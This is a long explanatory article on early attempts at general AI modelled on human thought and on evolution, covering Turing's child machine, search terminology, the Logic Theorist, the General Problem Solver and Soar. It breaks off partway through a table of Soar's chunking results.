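# Early AGI projects modelled on human thought and on evolution, and what they taught about optimisation

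## What did the builders want to copy, and why?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could handle the wide range of intellectual tasks that people handle, rather than one task such as chess. From the 1950s to the 2000s, several research groups tried to build one by copying human thinking or natural selection, the only two processes they knew of that had produced clever solutions to a wide range of problems. Some wrote programs that followed the steps a person takes when working on a problem. Others wrote programs that made altered copies of a candidate solution, discarded the worse ones and repeated the process with the rest.

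Thinking and natural selection are both optimisation processes, which means they reliably reach outcomes that rank high by some measure and are rare among all possible outcomes. Mathematicians find proofs, and some insects evolve to look like dead leaves, though chance alone would almost never produce either result. None of the projects reached general intelligence, and they remain interesting mainly for what their builders learned about optimisation.

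The aim of building AGI is older than the term. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, traces the research field of that name to a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001 and to a workshop of about forty people in 2006. Mainstream AI had turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, and many people at the workshop used "AGI" to mean what "AI" had originally meant. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Grace Solomonoff quotes their proposal in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Its topics already included machines that improve themselves.

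### Turing's child machine

Five years before that proposal, Alan Turing had suggested both kinds of copying in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper is famous for the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the last section, Turing asks how anyone could write a program good enough to play.

Turing thought that a billion binary digits of storage would probably be enough to play the imitation game satisfactorily, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded, so he wanted a faster method.

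Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. Turing likened this procedure to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

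Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for a helpful random mutation, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of the kind of mutation that will fix it.

Most of the experimenter's advantage over blind mutation depends on the condition "if he can trace", because an experimenter who cannot see why a machine fails can only try things and compare the results. Two pages later, Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He mainly had in mind the later education of a well-tried design, so the two remarks are in tension but do not contradict each other.

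Turing also saw a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. He concluded that the machine would also need a language in which to take instructions. Natural selection has no such second channel, since the only information that reaches a lineage is which of its members left offspring. Turing had built one small child machine himself and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching methods too unorthodox for this to count as a success.

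Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought random search would probably work better than systematic search, since many different behaviours would do. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example is odd because the only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the thirty-first try, while drawing numbers at random takes about 149 tries on average. Turing's point holds where solutions are plentiful. The number of solutions and their positions relative to one another matter more than whether the search is random or systematic.

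### The vocabulary of search

A small example can define the terms that both groups of builders needed. There are 64 strings of six binary digits, from 000000 to 111111. Together they form the *search space*, the set of all candidates that a process could in principle reach. The *objective*, which people who work with evolutionary methods call fitness, is the measure by which the process ranks candidates. If the objective is the number of ones, 010010 scores 2 and 111111 scores 6, the maximum.

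*Hill climbing* means repeatedly making a small change and keeping it if the objective does not fall. Here, each change flips one digit chosen at random. Starting from 010010, the climber keeps every flip that turns a zero into a one and undoes every flip that turns a one into a zero. It needs between twelve and thirteen flips on average to reach 111111, which is only a modest improvement on trying all 64 possible strings. David Fogel's *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994) uses the same objective with strings of 100 digits, of which there are about 10^30. A climber that starts with fifty ones still reaches all ones in about 450 flips. It is this fast only because the objective rises with every added one.

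If 000000 is now worth 7 and every other score stays the same, the climber that starts from 010010 still ends at 111111. It stays there because each of the six neighbouring strings scores only 5. The string 111111 is now a *local optimum*, a candidate better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. A climber can reach the best string, 000000, only if it starts there or at one of the six strings with a single 1.

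If instead 111111 scores 1 and every other string scores 0, almost all of the space is a *plateau*, a region where small changes make no difference to the objective. There the climber has no more guidance than someone guessing. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American south-west.

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that steers a search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success. "Never turn a one back into a zero" is a good heuristic under the original scoring because it prevents all the climber's wasted flips. Once 000000 scores 7, the same rule leads every climber away from the best string.

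The last term is *representation*, the language in which candidates are written. It determines which candidates count as neighbours, and therefore where a climber gets stuck. Suppose the six digits are a binary number between 0 and 63, and the objective is nearness to 32. The string 011111 stands for 31, only one away from the goal. Flipping one of its digits gives 63, 15, 23, 27, 29 or 30, all of which are further from 32. The climber is stuck at 31, because 32 is written 100000 and reaching it means flipping all six digits at once. If the candidates are whole numbers instead, and a small change adds or subtracts one, the same problem has no local optimum.

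Evolution fits this vocabulary easily. David Fogel writes it as a single equation,

x[t + 1] = s(v(x[t])),

where x[t] is the population at time t, v is random variation and s is selection. Hill climbing is roughly the case of a population of one. In living things selection acts on what an organism does and not on how its genes encode it. One gene usually affects several traits and one trait usually depends on several genes, so a small genetic change can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour. That is the problem of representation again, in biological form.

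Human reasoning can also be seen as a search, though a little less obviously. Turing noted that at each stage of a logical argument the rules permit a very large number of next steps. All of them are valid, and the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The search space is the set of possible chains of permitted steps, and skill is largely having good heuristics for choosing among them.

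By the Dartmouth summer of 1956, people with quite different tastes were stating the problem in these terms. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's notes from the meeting, which Grace Solomonoff reproduces, record a talk by the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Ashby was fascinated that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, so that selection is the only problem. John McCarthy, who had organised the meeting and chosen the name "artificial intelligence", held that the only real problem was how to speed up search. Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it. He wanted to start slowly, like organic evolution, and work up to more complex things.

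Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, was an electromechanical device of four units that rewired itself at random whenever it became unstable, until it happened on a stable arrangement. It kept no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning task A and then task B, it needed as long as before to relearn A. Blind variation with selection worked for four units, but the time needed to solve a problem grew exponentially with the number of units. Anyone who hoped to build a mind had to avoid that exponential growth, and the obvious processes to copy were human thought and evolution, which both seemed to have avoided it.

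### The reasons for copying

The simplest argument for imitation is that the originals exist. A human brain is a physical object that thinks, so some arrangement of matter can think. Machines also seemed fast enough. Turing estimated that the parts of a 1950 machine that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

Evolution gives a second existence proof, because it shows that a process with no foresight or understanding can produce a thinking thing. Course slides on *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, a 1966 book by Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, state that evolution led to intelligent natural systems, so evolutionary methods might also lead to intelligent artificial ones. Hal Finney's 1997 mailing-list post *Re: Genius Dogs* describes a later, purer version that another correspondent had credited to the engineer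 Eric Drexler. The proposal is to build a simulated world, fill it with simple programs that must solve problems to get food, let the better solvers leave more descendants, and run it without intervention for a few hundred million simulated years.

The two proofs establish less than they seem to. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible in a kilogram and a half of tissue, but nobody could tell by examining the tissue how it produces intelligence. Evolution is easier to describe, since variation, inheritance and selection fit in one line of algebra. But that line omits the size of the population, the length of the process and the richness of the environment, and the argument holds only if a computer can supply enough of all three. Drexler's recipe therefore included an estimate of how much computation it would need.

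Existence proofs mattered more because the builders had no theory of intelligence to design from. Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field's first years, that there was "no generally accepted theory" of intelligence. Researchers could still fall back on search. Minsky observed that even when we do not know how to solve a problem, we can program a machine to search through a large space of attempted solutions, though this is usually enormously inefficient. People and evolution evidently search large spaces without trying everything in them, so the builders copied one or the other to borrow whatever made that possible before anyone understood it.

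Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted a theory of psychology as well as a machine. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) held that the proper way to explain how someone solves a problem is to write a program that does the same. They wrote that a program describes behaviour only in the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and they were not comparing computer circuits with nerve cells. If the program is right, it predicts which problems a person will solve, roughly how long each will take and which hints will help. The theory needs a computer only because running the program is the practical way to find out what it predicts.

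Newell and colleagues tied their engineering to psychology. They built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, in the "firm belief" that a practicable program would have to use many of the processes that humans use. The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems they set it, most of them within five minutes. The main exhaustive method they had devised as an alternative would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This is strong evidence that heuristics matter, but weaker evidence that the heuristics must be human ones, because the program was compared only with brute force. Newell and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not fitted the program to data from human subjects. They noticed that it behaved in some ways like a person only after they had built it and it worked.

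Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, had also started by modelling people. In the 1950s he worked out a mathematical model of the human pilot as one component of an aircraft's control system. But in 1961 he began a research program to generate artificial intelligence by simulating evolution instead. The American Society for Cybernetics' biography *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel* contrasts this work with the AI of the time, which modelled human biological and psychological processes. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) describes the simplest form of the method, which randomly mutates a small abstract machine, tests parent and offspring against the history observed so far, and keeps whichever scores higher.

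The method was attractive because it did not assume that intelligence had to be human. David Fogel, Lawrence's son, reports that it rested on a definition of intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment, combined with the ability to turn the predictions into a suitable response in the light of a given goal. A faithful model of human problem-solving will have human habits and blind spots, whereas a machine evolved to predict and respond might be intelligent in its own way. People no longer designed the machine's reasoning themselves, but they still had to write down the goal, choose the symbols that represented the environment and decide which mutations were possible.

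### Aeroplanes do not flap their wings

The standard objection to both programs is that a thinking machine need not resemble a brain or evolve as the brain did, just as an aeroplane need not resemble a bird. People studied birds for centuries, but the aeroplanes they eventually built had fixed wings, propellers and no feathers, and aeroplanes now fly faster than any bird. On this view, anyone who copies the brain or its evolution may spend years reproducing features that thinking does not require.

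The inventors of the aeroplane did copy birds in part. Otto Lilienthal took the curve of his glider wings from storks, and the Wright brothers got the idea of balancing an aircraft by twisting its wings from watching birds soar. Inventors kept the curved wing but dropped the flapping. They could tell which to keep because they could put a wing on a test rig, change its shape and measure the lift. In the 1950s nobody could test the parts of human thinking this way, and there was no theory of which parts produced intelligence, so nobody knew which could be left out.

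In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson make this reply more generally. They argue that every approach to AGI takes some inspiration from human intelligence, so the useful question is where the similarity should lie. They complain that cognitive science mostly describes what people do, without separating what any thinking system would need from what is merely human. A builder needs to know why a mechanism exists, not just that people have it.

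Wang distinguishes projects by what they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, its outward behaviour, its ability to solve hard problems, its set of cognitive functions, or the principles that make its conduct rational. The best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue the others. Newell and colleagues had chosen to model thought at a level above the nerve cells, and even there they took no particular care to match their elementary operations to human ones.

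The imitators of evolution had to make the same choice, and three schools working from the same biology made different bets on which feature made natural evolution effective. According to David Fogel, the genetic algorithm, which John Holland and others developed, emphasises the chromosome, and its candidates are strings that exchange segments as chromosomes do in sexual reproduction. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel devised in Germany, emphasise changes in the behaviour of individuals. In Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming, each candidate stands for a whole species, and the method has no mating because species do not interbreed.

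The objection therefore shows the risks of imitation but does not refute it. A builder who copies without a theory will carry over some features that do nothing, which wastes time and computing power. Leaving out a feature that matters is worse, because the program then stops improving and the builder can't tell what is missing.

### The projects in order of date

- **1955–1956:** Newell and Simon work through the Logic Theorist by hand before it runs on a computer, as KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS* recounts; they present it in September 1956.
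- **1958:** Richard Friedberg of IBM publishes the first part of "A Learning Machine", an attempt to have a computer find its own programs by changing instructions at random.
- **1959:** Newell, Shaw and Simon report on the General Problem Solver, which they mean to work on many kinds of problem.
- **1961–1966:** Lawrence Fogel and his colleagues evolve small machines that predict sequences of symbols.
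- **1975:** Holland publishes *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the founding book on genetic algorithms.
- **1976 to the early 1980s:** Douglas Lenat writes AM, a program that looks for interesting mathematical concepts, and then Eurisko, which also revises its own heuristics.
- **Early 1980s:** John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell begin Soar, a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's tasks.
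- **1984:** Lenat starts Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.
- **1990–1994:** Thomas Ray releases self-copying programs into a simulated world called Tierra, John Koza publishes *Genetic Programming*, and Karl Sims evolves virtual creatures that swim and walk.
- **2000s:** Goertzel and his colleagues build Novamente and then OpenCog, which join a cognitive architecture to the evolution of programs.

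## How did the first programs imitate human problem solving?

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs as students often do, by starting from the theorem and working backwards to statements that would be enough to prove it. Its theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from a few logical axioms. Newell, Shaw and Simon had begun with chess and then tried geometry. They settled on logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia*, according to *In Pursuit of Mind*, a review of Newell's research by John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom (1992).

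In January 1956, before the program ran on a computer, Simon had members of his family act as its parts, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. He called this "nature imitating art imitating nature". The program produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August.

### Working backwards from the theorem

That first proof was of theorem 2.01: if p implies its own negation, then p is false. With − for "not", ∨ for "or" and ⊃ for "implies", the theorem is (p ⊃ −p) ⊃ −p. One of the axioms, (A ∨ A) ⊃ A, has a similar shape, and two changes turn it into the theorem:

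1. Put −p in place of A, which gives (−p ∨ −p) ⊃ −p.
2. *Principia* defines X ⊃ Y as −X ∨ Y, so rewrite −p ∨ −p as p ⊃ −p. The result is (p ⊃ −p) ⊃ −p.

Newell, Shaw and Simon called this method substitution in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The program had four methods in all:

- **Substitution:** find an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the wanted formula when letters are replaced and connectives rewritten.
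- **Detachment:** to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and try to prove A.
- **Forward chaining:** to prove "A implies C", find a known "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C".
- **Backward chaining:** to prove "A implies C", find a known "B implies C" and try to prove "A implies B".

Only substitution can finish a proof. Detachment and chaining replace the problem with a new one, which the program adds to a list and tries to solve with the same four methods. To save time, it also compares the rough shape of two formulas, such as the number of different letters in each, and skips pairs that differ too much. This test is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it sometimes rejects a theorem that would have worked.

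The exhaustive alternative works in the opposite direction, forward from the axioms. It derives everything that follows from them in one step, then everything that follows from those results, and continues until it reaches the wanted theorem, without using the theorem to guide the search. Newell and Simon's 1956 report for the RAND Corporation, *The Logic Theory Machine*, contrasts such systematic procedures with heuristics like the ones people use.

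Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If b steps are possible at each point and a proof takes d steps, there are b^d sequences to examine. The table shows how long a machine would take to try them all at a thousand sequences a second, first with ten choices at each point and then with three, after a heuristic rules out the other seven.

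| Steps in the proof | 10 choices at each step | 3 choices at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 seconds | a quarter of a second |
| 10 | 116 days | 1 minute |
| 20 | 3 billion years | 40 days |

A heuristic that discards seven choices in ten therefore saves far more than seventy per cent of the work. But the right-hand column also grows exponentially, so the heuristic only postpones the point at which problems become too long to search. Subgoals also reduce the search. If someone supplies the correct halfway point of a ten-step proof, the machine can search two five-step stretches, which takes 200 seconds even with ten choices at each step.

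The Logic Theorist failed on fourteen of its 52 theorems, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. Its builders knew it could never prove one of the fourteen, and believed it could never prove another. It found a better proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's, as History of Information notes. Newell and his colleagues submitted that proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it, according to a message in the mailing-list discussion *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*.

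### A faster prover without heuristics

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program at IBM that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding the time for reading and printing. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports that it took about 3 seconds to prove theorem 2.45 and 6 seconds to prove 2.31. The Logic Theorist had needed 12 minutes for 2.45 and had stopped without a proof of 2.31 after 23 minutes. The times are not strictly comparable because the two programs ran on different computers, but the difference in hardware does not explain why the Logic Theorist failed to prove fourteen of the theorems.

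Hao Wang's program also works backwards. It writes a theorem with an arrow, meaning that if everything on the left is true then something on the right is true. It then removes the logical connectives one at a time, each by a fixed rule. Theorem 2.45, which says that if "P or Q" is false then P is false, goes like this:

1. −(P ∨ Q) → −P
2. → −P, P ∨ Q
3. P → P ∨ Q
4. P → P, Q

P appears on both sides of the arrow in the last line, so the theorem holds. The program has no choices to make because it always removes the leftmost connective, and only one rule fits it. Some rules split a formula in two, but each line is simpler than the one before, so the process must end. The program needs no heuristic because Hao Wang, building on work by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, had found a representation that leaves almost nothing to search.

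Newell and his colleagues chose not to use standard algorithms such as truth tables because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), the mathematician Martin Davis likewise points out that Hao Wang's program did not give proofs in Whitehead and Russell's style. Wang wrote that his rivals "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife", and could not see why his own proofs were less acceptable. He also thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm.

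Hao Wang's criticism of the Logic Theorist is right as a point about engineering, since his own algorithm easily beat the program's heuristics. It is a weaker objection to the program as a model of human thought, since few people prove theorems by stripping out connectives in a fixed order. Wang also agreed that partial strategies would be worth studying where no efficient general algorithm exists, as in number theory. Most problems that people face in life also lack such an algorithm.

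### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods were all specific to logic. When Newell and Simon compared its behaviour with transcripts of people working on logic problems, they found that it also lacked a method people seemed to use, which was to choose each step by how much it would narrow the gap between what they had and what they wanted. Newell and Simon named this *means-ends analysis*, and in 1957 they and Shaw began to build it into a program that would keep the method separate from the facts about any particular task. They called the program the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

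GPS describes every task in the same terms. *Objects* are situations or expressions, and *operators* are the actions that change one object into another. *Differences* are the ways two objects can fail to match. A *table of connections* lists the operators that can help reduce each difference. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to be in Menlo Park, California. The difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the table links long distances to flying. The traveller cannot fly yet, because he is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become problems to solve in the same way.

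The program sets itself goals of three types, and each can give rise to the others:

- **Transform** object A into object B. GPS compares them, and if they differ it sets the goal of reducing the most important difference.
- **Reduce** a difference. GPS looks in the table for a suitable operator and sets the goal of applying it.
- **Apply** an operator to an object. If the object has the form that the operator needs, GPS applies it. Otherwise it sets the goal of transforming the object into that form.

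Newell (1963) works through a small logic problem in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*. The task is to turn R · (−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R, where the dot means "and". The last steps also appear in the online summary *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*.

1. GPS finds that R is on the wrong side. The table links differences of position to the rule that A · B may become B · A. Applying it gives (−P ⊃ Q) · R.
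2. The right-hand parts now match, but the left-hand parts have different connectives, ⊃ and ∨. The table offers a rule that exchanges A ∨ B for −(−A · −B). This rule does not fit an expression with ⊃, so GPS would first have to change the connective, which is what it wanted the rule for. It rejects the subgoal as no easier than the goal above it.
3. GPS tries another rule for connectives, which turns A ⊃ B into −A ∨ B. The two negations in front of P cancel, and the result is (P ∨ Q) · R.
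4. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives (Q ∨ P) · R, and the problem is solved.

The run takes sixteen goals. Each goal took up 100 to 150 words of memory, and the version Newell describes had less than 16,000 words of working space, enough for perhaps 160 goals at most. The program therefore had to reject hopeless subgoals early, which is also a plausible account of what people do.

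### Laying the transcript beside the trace

To find out whether GPS resembled people, Newell and Simon asked subjects to think aloud while solving problems. Psychologists call the transcript a *thinking-aloud protocol*. Newell and Simon divided it into single steps and compared them with the program's printed trace on the same problem. This is a much stricter test than counting how many problems each can solve. Newell and colleagues had said in 1958 that a theory of problem solving should also predict the incidental events along the way, and a protocol records many of them.

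On logic problems, the trace of the General Problem Solver (GPS) often matched the transcripts of people thinking aloud. Subjects searched among the permitted rules and frequently picked one because it would remove a difference they had just mentioned. But in a comparison Newell and Simon published in 1961, a student realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct the step. GPS had no process for revising an earlier step in this way.

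Laird and Rosenbloom describe other ways the program differed from people. Subjects would briefly ignore the details of a problem, sketch a short plan and then fill it in. Newell and Simon added a planning method that first solved a simplified version of the problem, but the program never switched between plan and detail as freely as people did. Its subroutines also tended to go ever further down one line of attack because they took no account of the wider problem. In number puzzles, many of the subjects' decisions depended on some feature of the current situation and had little to do with its distance from the goal. Newell came to think that the knowledge behind such decisions should take the form of many separate if-then rules, each applying whenever its condition holds. This idea eventually led to Soar.

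The agreement on logic is weaker evidence than it looks. Newell and Simon (1976) acknowledge in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that many of the basic mechanisms of GPS came from careful analysis of thinking-aloud protocols. A program built from transcripts of people solving logic problems ought to solve such problems much as they did. GPS did worse on a new task, which is a better test. The psychologist James Greeno studied a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Stellan Ohlsson (2012) reports in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Greeno found people solve it in short runs of correct forward moves, without building up the stack of subgoals that one would expect from GPS.

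The method was also too slow to use on many people. Newell and Simon's analysis of one person working for twenty minutes on one number puzzle fills 95 pages. Ohlsson, who used the method himself, estimates that each solution takes 10 to 30 hours to analyse. Studying so few people is a problem because people use different kinds of strategy, which can't be averaged. Given a verbal puzzle about the order of coloured blocks in a stack, some of Ohlsson's subjects pictured the whole stack, while others eliminated the possible answers one by one. A close match between a program and a protocol therefore shows that such a process is enough to produce what one person did on one occasion, but it is little evidence about people in general. By the 1990s psychologists had largely stopped using the method.

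### How general was it?

George Ernst and Newell put the word "general" to the test, and published the full results in 1969. They wanted to widen the range of tasks that GPS could handle without necessarily making it better at any of them. They gave it eleven kinds of task:

- moving the missionaries and cannibals, and a similar puzzle about a father and his sons
- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs
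- measuring water with two jugs
- turning three coins to show the same face
- getting a monkey to some bananas
- integrating simple mathematical expressions
- proving a theorem in the predicate calculus, a richer logic than that of the Logic Theorist
- parsing a sentence
- continuing a series of letters
- crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which Leonhard Euler had proved impossible in the eighteenth century

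GPS solved the ten problems that have solutions, a remarkable range for a single program in the 1960s. But the problems were mostly easy, and someone had to specify the objects, operators and differences by hand for each kind of task. The difficulty was representation, the subject of an earlier report on the work, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967).

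According to Newell's guide, the general core of the 1963 version took 4,700 words of memory. Logic needed another 2,100 words and the missionaries puzzle another 900, or about 31 and 16 per cent of the combined totals. The programmer's contribution was larger than these percentages, because the task-specific part contained most of the insight into the task, including the table of connections and a ranking of the differences by importance. Ohlsson concludes that the mechanism was not really independent of the task, since people had to make a new table for each type of problem.

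The number puzzle from the 95-page analysis shows how much a representation can reduce search. The solver must replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. The other nine letters and nine digits allow 362,880 possible assignments. Laird and Rosenbloom note that the puzzle becomes easier if the solver also keeps track of the carries between columns and of which digits must be odd. D + D is 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. R is then the last digit of L + L + 1, which must be odd. In the column O + E = O, E has to be 9 because 0 is taken. R is also 5 plus G, perhaps with a carry, so it has to be 7. After these four short inferences, only 720 assignments remain. A person who decides to write down carries can therefore rule out most assignments before any search begins, and with GPS the programmer always made such decisions.

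### When the way forward leads back

Means-ends analysis has a weakness that better programming does not remove. It measures progress by the differences it can detect between the current state and the goal, but some problems can be solved only by temporarily increasing those differences. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, this happens after five crossings of the standard solution, when two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank and the boat has to go back for the last one of each. If one missionary rows it back, the cannibals outnumber the missionary left on the far bank. If one cannibal does, the cannibals outnumber the missionary on the near bank. The only legal move that does not undo the previous one is to send back one missionary and one cannibal, which reduces the number of people across from four to two, the same as before the last crossing.

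The puzzle is difficult because the necessary move looks like a mistake. The search space is small. Legal moves can reach only 16 positions, and a program that tried them all and remembered where it had been would finish almost at once. Hill climbers get stuck at local optima for the same reason, and Minsky analysed the same problem in programs that improve by trial and error.

GPS was less likely than a plain hill climber to get stuck when a solution required moving away from the goal. A traveller whose airport lies to the east will drive east in order to fly west, and GPS could find such a detour because being at the airport is a condition of flying. It could move away from the goal whenever its table of connections and the conditions of its operators led it to. In the river-crossing puzzle, however, no operator has "send two people back" as its condition. GPS could still solve the puzzle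 by giving up on goals that failed and trying other operators, but the table no longer guided its search at that step.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon had drawn a much larger claim from twenty years of such programs by 1975, when they received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their published award lecture defines a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. It has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the machine can carry out. Any ordinary computer with enough memory is a physical symbol system.

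Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system could in principle be generally intelligent if organised the right way. Newell and Simon cite as evidence the growing list of tasks that programs could perform. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Their evidence for this is the success of programs like GPS as models of human thought, and the lack of any comparably precise rival theory.

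The claim of sufficiency is hard to dispute for anyone who thinks a computer could be intelligent, but it is of little use to a builder because a system's intelligence depends on how it is organised. The claim of necessity is bolder and has less evidence to support it. The models fitted a few people on a few tasks, and the lack of rivals in 1976 could not rule out later ones. Neural networks are the obvious candidate for a later rival, because their abilities depend on large numbers of adjusted connection strengths, few of which represent anything on their own.

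Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating expressions and changing them step by step until one passes a test for being a solution. In chess the test is easy to write, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but programs lack a way to produce only the moves that lead to it: "Move generators there are; winning move generators there are not." The General Problem Solver (GPS) came closest to having such a generator where a programmer had already worked out which operator removes which difference between the current state and the goal. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) records that Newell spent much of his later career trying to overcome the inflexibility of these early programs.

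## Why did models of human cognition not grow into general intelligence?

Newell built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom to address the inflexibility of GPS. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge in separate if-then rules, called *production rules*, instead of GPS's hand-made tables. Both the programmer and Soar itself can add knowledge one rule at a time. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, give the project's goal as a system capable of general intelligence and of running without a user's supervision. Soar was the fullest attempt to build such a system from a theory of human problem solving, and its builders carefully measured the effects of its learning.

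### How Soar decides and learns

Like GPS, Soar treats every task as a search that uses operators to turn one state into another. A working memory describes the current situation. Each decision has two phases:

1. Every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires. Some rules add facts, and others add preferences, such as "this operator is better than that one". This continues until no more rules can fire.
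2. A fixed procedure reads the preferences. If they single out one choice, Soar makes it.

If the preferences are incomplete or contradict one another, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It automatically creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse, and can use all its rules to do so. In the eight-puzzle, for example, eight numbered tiles slide around a frame with one empty cell. Two tiles may be able to move into that cell, and Soar may have no rule for choosing between them. In the subgoal, Soar gives a move a positive score if it puts a tile in its final place, a negative score if it moves a tile out of its final place, and zero otherwise. Soar then forms a preference for the move with the higher score, which ends the impasse. If Soar reaches another impasse inside a subgoal, it creates a further subgoal below it.

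*Chunking* turns the result of a subgoal into a new rule. Suppose Soar enters a subgoal knowing facts A to F. It derives two intermediate facts from C, D, E and F, then uses them to reach the result J. Chunking traces this reasoning backwards, leaves out A and B because they played no part, and stores the rule "if C, D, E and F, then J". It also replaces particular objects with variables so the rule covers similar cases. The next time those conditions hold, the rule produces J immediately and no impasse occurs. Rosenbloom and Newell originally proposed chunking to explain why people get faster with practice.

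The other leading cognitive architecture, ACT-R, is mainly a tool for psychologists. John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it to predict how long people take over a task and what mistakes they make. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds, while Soar fires every rule that matches. ACT-R also forgets. Each stored fact has an activation, which in the simplest case is

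B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …),

where each t is the time since one past use of the fact. The time needed to recall the fact is proportional to e^−B, so a fact used only once takes five times as long to recall after 100 seconds as after 4 seconds. Anderson argued that such forgetting is sensible, because the facts that people have used often and recently are the ones they are most likely to need again. Soar had no comparable way to let a rule fade. Chunking only added rules, and the program could not inspect, change or delete them.

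### When learning makes a program slower

Soar learns by chunking, which means remembering how it solved each subproblem so that it can solve problems faster. Tambe and colleagues compared its performance on eight small tasks before and after chunking by timing its *matching*, the work of finding which rules apply before each action. In the last column of the table, a figure below 1 means that total matching time increased after learning.

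| Task | Actions fell by a factor of | Matching time per action rose by a factor of | Speed-up in total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Farmer puzzle | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| Finding a path on a grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
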